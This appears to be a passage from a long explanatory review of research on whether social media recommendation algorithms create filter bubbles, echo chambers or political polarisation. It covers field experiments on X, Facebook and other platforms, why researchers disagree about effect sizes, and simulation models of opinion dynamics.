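Switching the algorithm on also led more people to follow conservative accounts. Among participants who let the researchers see whom they followed, 11.7% of those who switched it on followed such accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it on raised follows of conservative political activists by 0.18 SD (95% interval 0.05 to 0.32). Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

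A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so it can preserve the effects of an algorithm that influenced whom they follow. Suppose the algorithm shows someone posts by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she likes them and follows the activist. If she then returns to the chronological feed, she will keep seeing the activist's posts, and may see a lot of them if the activist posts more often than her friends do.

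Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this. After the seven weeks, they looked at participants' chronological feeds, including those of people who were using the algorithm. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched the algorithm on than for those who hadn't (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). There had been no such difference before the experiment.

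This may also explain the results on Facebook. Guess and colleagues changed the order of posts in users' feeds, but the users kept the friends and pages they had gathered over years with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a 2018 experiment in which people gave up Facebook altogether did reduce political polarisation. Leaving the platform removes both the algorithm and the posts from followed accounts.

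The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that opinions moved. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study, and the researchers did not randomise whom people followed, so they can't show that the new accounts caused the change in opinions. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also more often white and college-educated than the rest, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not alter the results, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may react to it differently for reasons the study did not measure.

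### Why a move to the right is not the same as polarisation

If an algorithm moves everybody to the right by the same amount, people's opinions change but the political camps stay equally far apart. Let $m_R$ be the average opinion of Republicans and $m_D$ that of Democrats, with higher numbers more conservative. If the two averages move by $s_R$ and $s_D$, the gap changes from $m_R-m_D$ to

$$(m_R-m_D)+(s_R-s_D).$$

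The gap between the parties grows only if Republicans move further right than Democrats do. Even then, people might not feel any colder toward the other party.

On X, the effect seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly changed their views. If 46% of users did not move and the average shift across all users was 0.12 SD, the others would have moved by about 0.22 SD. That would push the two groups apart on these issues, even though their feelings toward each other stayed the same. However, Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. The experiment gives good evidence of a shift to the right, weak evidence of growing disagreement over policy, and no evidence of growing hostility.

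X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts shown to Democrats from 5.4% to 9.3%, and the share shown to Republicans and Independents from 52.4% to 54.2%. This doesn't fit the usual account of a filter bubble either, because a system that gave people more of what they already agreed with would show Democrats less conservative content. Among posts from activists, however, the algorithm favoured each group's own side.

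The direction of the shift on X may depend on who owns the platform and when the data were collected. These data come from 2023, the year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

### More or fewer hostile posts

The Meta experiments changed which people users heard from. Other researchers have changed how hostile the posts in users' feeds are, and this has had more effect on how users feel about the other party. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political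 posts for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

The study lasted ten days, and the researchers did not change the feeds for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, they then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, whose members saw 91% fewer of these posts as a result. In the other, with 529 people, they added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, so those users saw 23% more hostile posts.

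At the end, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, 3.24 degrees warmer (1.21 to 5.27) and 2.56 degrees colder (0.59 to 4.53). Adding and removing hostile posts had opposite effects, as expected if the posts are the cause. But the intervals are wide and some end close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

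Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading. Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more, but the researchers found no difference in emotions when they surveyed people afterwards. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so few are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

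The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows that a feed can affect how people feel about the other party, but not that X's own algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. The researchers suspect it does, because political posts get more engagement than other posts and the algorithm promotes posts that get engagement. But they also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which weakens the argument.

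Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one by asking people how they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. Compared with tweets from the chronological feed, those the algorithm selected made people feel better about their own side and worse about the other. These immediate reactions may have faded. Gauthier and colleagues, who surveyed people after seven weeks, found no change in affective polarisation when people switched the algorithm on.

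### Five alternative feeds over six months

Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment to find out whether a better algorithm could reduce polarisation. Their browser extension changed the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer, from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample consisted of 9,386 people, with 2,729 in the control group and between 1,312 and 1,444 in each of five groups with a different algorithm:

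- one moved up posts that expressed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage;
- a third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- a fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both parties to value;
- and a fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

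Taking all five together, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, which was significant at the 5% level. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Only part of this came from people feeling warmer toward the other side, because they also felt cooler toward their own. There was no significant effect on empathy for the other side or on support for political violence.

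Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, and take the similarity as a sign that the results may be replicable. The two numbers measure slightly different things, because Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the other party. Both effects are small enough to be compatible with most of the earlier null results. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but not one as small as 0.027 SD.

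Two of the algorithms had statistically significant effects individually. The one that ranked insults and outrage lower and constructive posts higher reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044 SD. The estimates for the other three also pointed toward less polarisation but could easily have arisen by chance.

One of those three algorithms challenged stereotypes. For example, it might show a Republican a post in which a liberal takes a typically conservative position, which was meant to make the other side seem less uniform. People with this feed reported worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.064 SD), as did those who got extra news (0.068 SD). Both algorithms added posts from accounts users didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have replaced posts people valued.

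On average, the five algorithms reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. The extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where they do most of their reading, so a platform that used such an algorithm on every device might reduce polarisation more. Doing so might also change what people choose to post.

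### Results by race, gender and age

These experiments compared political groups more often than demographic ones. Nyhan and colleagues tested whether the effects differed by ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy and earlier exposure to like-minded or political content. None of their 272 estimates for such subgroups was significant after correction for the number of tests. They also found no differences by age. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, political interest, YouTube use or college education. Neither team listed race or gender among the characteristics it checked.

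Piccardi and colleagues say that their changes to the feed did not affect any demographic group disproportionately. Stray and colleagues put their subgroup results in a supplement and do not discuss any results by race, gender or age in the main paper. Gauthier and colleagues used race, gender and age only to adjust their estimates, and say that they did not analyse the effects by gender.

They would have struggled to do more with their sample. Of the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, 82% were white, which leaves about 217 others, or roughly 108 for each feed. By the same rule of thumb as for the restaurant adverts, a comparison of groups that size would reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.38 SD, three times the average effect on political views. The experiment therefore probably could not have shown whether X's algorithm affected Black or Hispanic users'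 opinions twice as much as the average or not at all.

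## Why do researchers disagree about the size of the effect?

Researchers disagree partly because they use the same words for different things. They also disagree about what the randomised experiments leave out. Most of these experiments measure the average change in individual users over weeks or months. Sceptics take the small effects as a sign that recommendations do little. Others think the larger harms affect only a few people, build up over years or work by changing what everybody posts. These harms are possible, but the fact that an experiment can't rule them out isn't evidence that they exist.

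### One label for several phenomena

*What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) traces the conflicting results to the original idea of the filter bubble, which was so ambiguous that researchers had to supply their own interpretations. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) lists some of the resulting definitions. The media researcher Axel Bruns defines a filter bubble as a group of people who choose to communicate mainly with each other and exclude outsiders, so someone who reads a very narrow feed alone isn't in one. Leysen and colleagues define it as a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. By that definition, someone whose feed shrinks from ten topics to nine is in a filter bubble, but someone whose feed has covered a single topic since the first day isn't.

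The MovieLens study of people who followed recommendations could support either side. The recommended lists became narrower over time, so they were filter bubbles by the second definition, but users who followed them lost less variety than users who ignored them.

In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) analysed 40 studies and found that researchers had looked for filter bubbles in three places: the system's recommendations, users' behaviour and users' preferences. The simulation by Anwar and colleagues, for example, measured behaviour, while Jiang and colleagues measured changes in taste. Two such studies can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. Albert and colleagues name only six studies that isolated users' characteristics, such as age, gender or education. In one, the number of friends and liked pages predicted who was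 in a filter bubble better than demographic traits.

The answer also depends on the method. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 129 studies of social media, of which 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Most studies (85) analysed data from the platforms, typically by mapping who follows or reposts whom and checking whether people in the same cluster had similar views. These studies tended to find echo chambers, while the 20 surveys, most of which asked people about everything they read and watch, tended not to.

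The two methods can give different but accurate results for the same person. Suppose a woman reposts 20 political posts in a month, all by people on her own side. Of the political posts she sees, 30% come from the other side, and she also watches the evening news on television. A study of reposts would put her in an echo chamber, but a survey of her media use would not. Results can differ even between two networks on one platform. One study in the review found separate political camps in a Twitter network of Catalan parliamentarians, but not in their retweets.

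Each method also has its own errors. Platform data overrepresent very active, partisan users. Some studies infer people's politics from their connections and then report that people connect with others who share their politics, which is circular. Survey respondents may forget what they saw or exaggerate how varied it was.

Hartmann and colleagues describe the 76 supportive studies as showing that like-minded people cluster together, which people also do offline, so these studies don't measure what recommender systems do. More than 50 of the 129 studies covered the United States, and studies there and in the UK supported echo chambers more often than studies in Germany, France or the Netherlands. Hartmann and colleagues point out that divided societies might produce divided networks rather than the reverse.

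### The sceptics' case

Bruns (2019), in *Filter Bubble*, argues that there is little evidence for filter bubbles or echo chambers. He writes that people who use search engines and social media generally get centrist news, which is if anything more varied than what non-users get. He thinks the idea's popularity has distracted researchers from more important questions. He considers polarisation a serious problem, but says its causes are social and technology alone can't fix them.

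Several other findings support him. Many people pay little attention to politics, so they are unlikely to be in a political echo chamber. Strong partisans often read the other side too. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani cite a study in which visitors to white supremacist websites were twice as likely as Yahoo News readers to visit the *New York Times* site in the same month. Above all, if recommendations strongly changed most people's politics within a few months, experiments with more than 20,000 users should have detected it.

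This is a good case against the popular idea that algorithms cut ordinary people off from opposing views, but it is weaker against smaller claims. People who use social media may have been more interested in news to begin with, so the platforms may not be the cause of their more varied news diet. A partisan may also reach a newspaper article through an ally's post ridiculing it. And evidence about news is of little help in judging whether a film service shows women too many romances.

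### A few large effects can disappear in an average

Suppose a recommender moves 2% of users by one standard deviation (SD), all in the same direction, and has no effect on anybody else. The average moves by 0.02 SD. In a trial with 1,000 people in each of two groups, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{1000}}\approx 0.09$$

A recommender can have a substantial effect on a small share of users but little effect on the average. If it substantially changed 2% of users and left the rest unchanged, the average change could be only 0.02 standard deviations (SD). On a platform with 100 million users, that 2% would be two million people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.02 SD, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. A much smaller trial would usually report no significant effect.

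Counting people with extreme views wouldn't help much. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 23 people in 1,000 are more than two standard deviations above the average. Moving a random 2% of users up by one standard deviation would raise that number to about 25, and chance alone often produces a larger difference.

Trials measure effects on minority users less precisely because they include fewer of them. If a group makes up 5% of users, a trial with about 1,000 people on each side has about 50 of its members on each, and the margin of error for them is 0.39 SD. Even if a fifth of the group moved by one SD, the group's average would move by only 0.2 SD. Researchers would need about 390 members on each side to detect this reliably, which means almost 16,000 participants if they recruit at random. And if some members become more typical of their group while others become more like the majority,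 the average change could be zero however large the trial is.

Random recruitment works especially badly for studying rare habits. In the YouTube study by Chen and colleagues, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. A random sample of 2,000 similar people would include about 12 of these heavy viewers. Researchers studying how recommendations affect them have to recruit them deliberately.

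However, a trial would also find an average effect close to zero if nobody had changed. Anyone who claims that the harm is hidden in a subgroup should therefore name the subgroup beforehand. Nyhan and colleagues found no clear effects in the subgroups they checked in their Facebook experiment, which makes large effects in those groups less likely.

### Weeks of treatment and years of use

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani suggest that opinions may change through years of exposure to recurring themes instead of through single posts. Whether a small effect builds up depends on how long each change lasts. Suppose each week's recommendations move a person's opinion by $d$, and a share $r$ of the accumulated change survives until the following week. After $t$ weeks, the total change is

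$$d\,\frac{1-r^{t}}{1-r},$$

or simply $d\times t$ if nothing fades. With a weekly push of 0.005 SD that never fades, the change is 0.03 SD after six weeks and 2.6 SD after ten years. If 90% survives each week, the change is 0.023 SD after six weeks, but it never exceeds 0.05. A six-week trial with a margin of 0.09 SD could detect neither effect, let alone tell them apart.

The Integrity Institute therefore considers the small effects in Meta's experiments consistent with a large total effect. But they are equally consistent with a small one. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years, or about 0.28 SD per decade, so recommendations can't have added 2.6 SD in a decade unless something else cancelled nearly all of that.

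The few experiments that followed up afterwards found different results. The effects of Spotify's personal podcast lists soon faded, while X's algorithm left people following more conservative accounts. Surveying participants again months after a trial ends would show how much of the effect lasts, without requiring a ten-year trial.

A feedback loop could also amplify a small effect, but only if every link in it is fairly strong. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani divide the loop into three links: what people engage with affects what the system shows, what it shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. Suppose a change of one unit in engagement changes the recommendations by 0.5 units, a change of one unit in the recommendations changes opinion by 0.1, and a change of one unit in opinion changes engagement by 0.5. One trip around the loop returns 0.5 ×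 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 of the original change. Adding up all later trips gives

$$1+0.025+0.025^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.025}\approx 1.026,$$

so the loop makes the original change less than 3% larger. If each trip returned 90% of the change, the total would be ten times the original. Researchers can't yet say which case is closer to the truth, because studies of the three links measure content and opinions in different ways. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani think that all three links probably exist in some form, but that their effects may be small and depend on the context.

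### What everybody else posts

In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails on social networks. Relying on it can also cause researchers to miss much of what an algorithm does.

Suppose that 10% of posts on a platform would be hostile if everyone had a chronological feed. Ranking by engagement rewards hostility, so people write more hostile posts, until these make up 15% of all posts. The ranking also moves hostile posts up, so they make up 20% of what the average user sees. If researchers switch a few thousand users to a chronological feed, the hostile share of those feeds falls from 20% to 15%. If the platform switched everyone, it would eventually fall to 10%. The trial therefore measures only half of the effect, and recruiting a few thousand more people wouldn't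 change that.

In a November commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages and people who post learn what spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Clementson therefore thinks the risks to the wider information environment can be serious even if results on short-term persuasion are mixed.

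The argument depends on ranking favouring the harmful messages and on people changing what they post in response. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts on X got no more engagement than moderate ones, so the first condition isn't always met. In interviews, Black women and femmes who make videos say that the platform forces them into a few standard stories. This gives some support to the second condition, though interviews can't show how often it happens. If they make those videos, viewers see more stereotypes even in a feed that doesn't personalise anything.

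Researchers could measure such effects by giving whole clusters of connected users the same feed. This is hard on a large social network because people in different clusters are also connected to each other.

### Echo chambers without a personalised feed

Changing the ranking for everybody might also achieve less than critics of algorithms hope. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 users. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to simulate each user, with a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody.

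The researchers measured political sorting with the E–I index,

$$\frac{E-I}{E+I},$$

where $E$ is the number of follows between political groups and $I$ the number within them. It averaged −0.84, which means that 92% of follows stayed within a group. Users with more partisan profiles also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation.

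Larooij and Törnberg conclude that echo chambers can form without a recommendation algorithm. Their basic model did include a simple one, which filled half of each ten-post timeline with popular posts by people the user didn't follow. But when the researchers chose those posts by recency instead, users sorted themselves just as strongly. Attention spread more evenly across users, but the link between extreme views and popularity became stronger.

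They also tested five other changes. Showing people more posts from the other party made little difference. Favouring posts that expressed empathy and reasoning reduced sorting the most, but 87% of follows were still within a group.

Sceptics can use these results to argue that the ranking wasn't the cause. People who worry about whole platforms can reply that following and reposting are part of the platform too, and that trials of different rankings leave them in place. But the simulation is weak evidence for either view. A language model that plays a Republican may be more partisan than real Republicans, because it learned from text about them. Two other language models produced the same pattern, but they probably learned from similar text. The simulation also measured who followed whom, not whether anyone's opinions changed.

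The size of a simulated effect can also depend on the number of users. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025), simulated users formed less tightly knit groups if the platform introduced recommendations later. The difference was 10% with 100 users and 6% with 5,000. Koley and Digrajkar describe their percentages as illustrations, not forecasts.

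### Models that give opposite answers

Mathematical models of opinion let researchers study a whole platform over a long time, but they have to assume how people influence each other. In a bounded-confidence model, people move toward opinions close to their own and ignore the rest. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, used this rule for 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1. A user with opinion $x$ who sees posts with opinions $\tau$ moves to

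$$x+\alpha\times\text{average of }(\tau-x)\text{ over posts with }|\tau-x|<0.45 .$$

Suppose a user at 0 sees posts at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The third post is too distant to count, and the first two are on average 0.3 away, so the user moves to 0.03. Users could also unfollow someone they disagreed with and follow whoever wrote a recommended post they agreed with.

When the system recommended the posts closest to each user's opinion, the network split into like-minded clusters before opinions moved far apart. Polarisation came later but ended up stronger than when the system recommended posts by people with shared contacts. A researcher who compared the two systems early on could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who compared them later.

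In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, Araújo (2026) models users who move toward opinions less than 0.3 away from their own, ignore those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, and move away from more distant ones. Without this repulsion, a platform that ignored users' opinions brought users together, while one that showed them similar opinions preserved echo chambers. With the repulsion, the platform that ignored opinions polarised users the most.

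The reason is that two camps now push each other apart whenever they meet. If the camps are at $+y$ and $-y$, the share of posts that a user sees from the other camp is

$$p(y)=\frac{E(2y)}{E(0)+E(2y)},$$

where $E(\Delta)$ is how strongly the platform favours posts at a distance $\Delta$ from the user's opinion. The speed at which the camps separate is proportional to $p(y)\times y$. The table gives the share for camps at ±0.5, calculated from Araújo's settings, and how far the average user was from the centre at the end of the simulations.

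| What the platform favours | Posts from the other camp | Final distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| No particular opinions | 50% | 1.00 |
| Opinions like the user's own | 2% | 0.79 |
| Controversial opinions | Over 99% | 0.95 |

At this point, the camps separate about 28 times as fast on the platform that ignores opinions as on the one that favours similar opinions. They separate fastest on the controversial platform. They slow down there near the ends of the scale, because the other camp's posts are then too distant for the platform to favour.

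Evidence for repulsion is mixed, as Araújo acknowledges. Studies that follow social networks over time support it, but laboratory experiments have found little sign of it. In a field experiment by Bail and colleagues, Republicans who saw liberal posts for a month became substantially more conservative. But in Levy's experiment, asking people to subscribe to news from the other side made them feel slightly less hostile toward that side. People who switched on X's algorithm saw more conservative posts and moved to the right, which also fits attraction better. Repulsion may explain some cases, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming it for everyone.

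Neither model includes a post's tone, although the experiments by Piccardi and colleagues suggest that hostility affects how people feel about the other party. Both models also start with opinions spread evenly over the scale, so neither begins with a minority. If researchers added a small group that mostly saw the majority's posts, attraction would move its members toward the majority if their opinions were close enough, while repulsion would move them further away if their opinions were distant enough. Whether the model predicted assimilation or exaggeration could therefore depend on which rule the researchers assumed.
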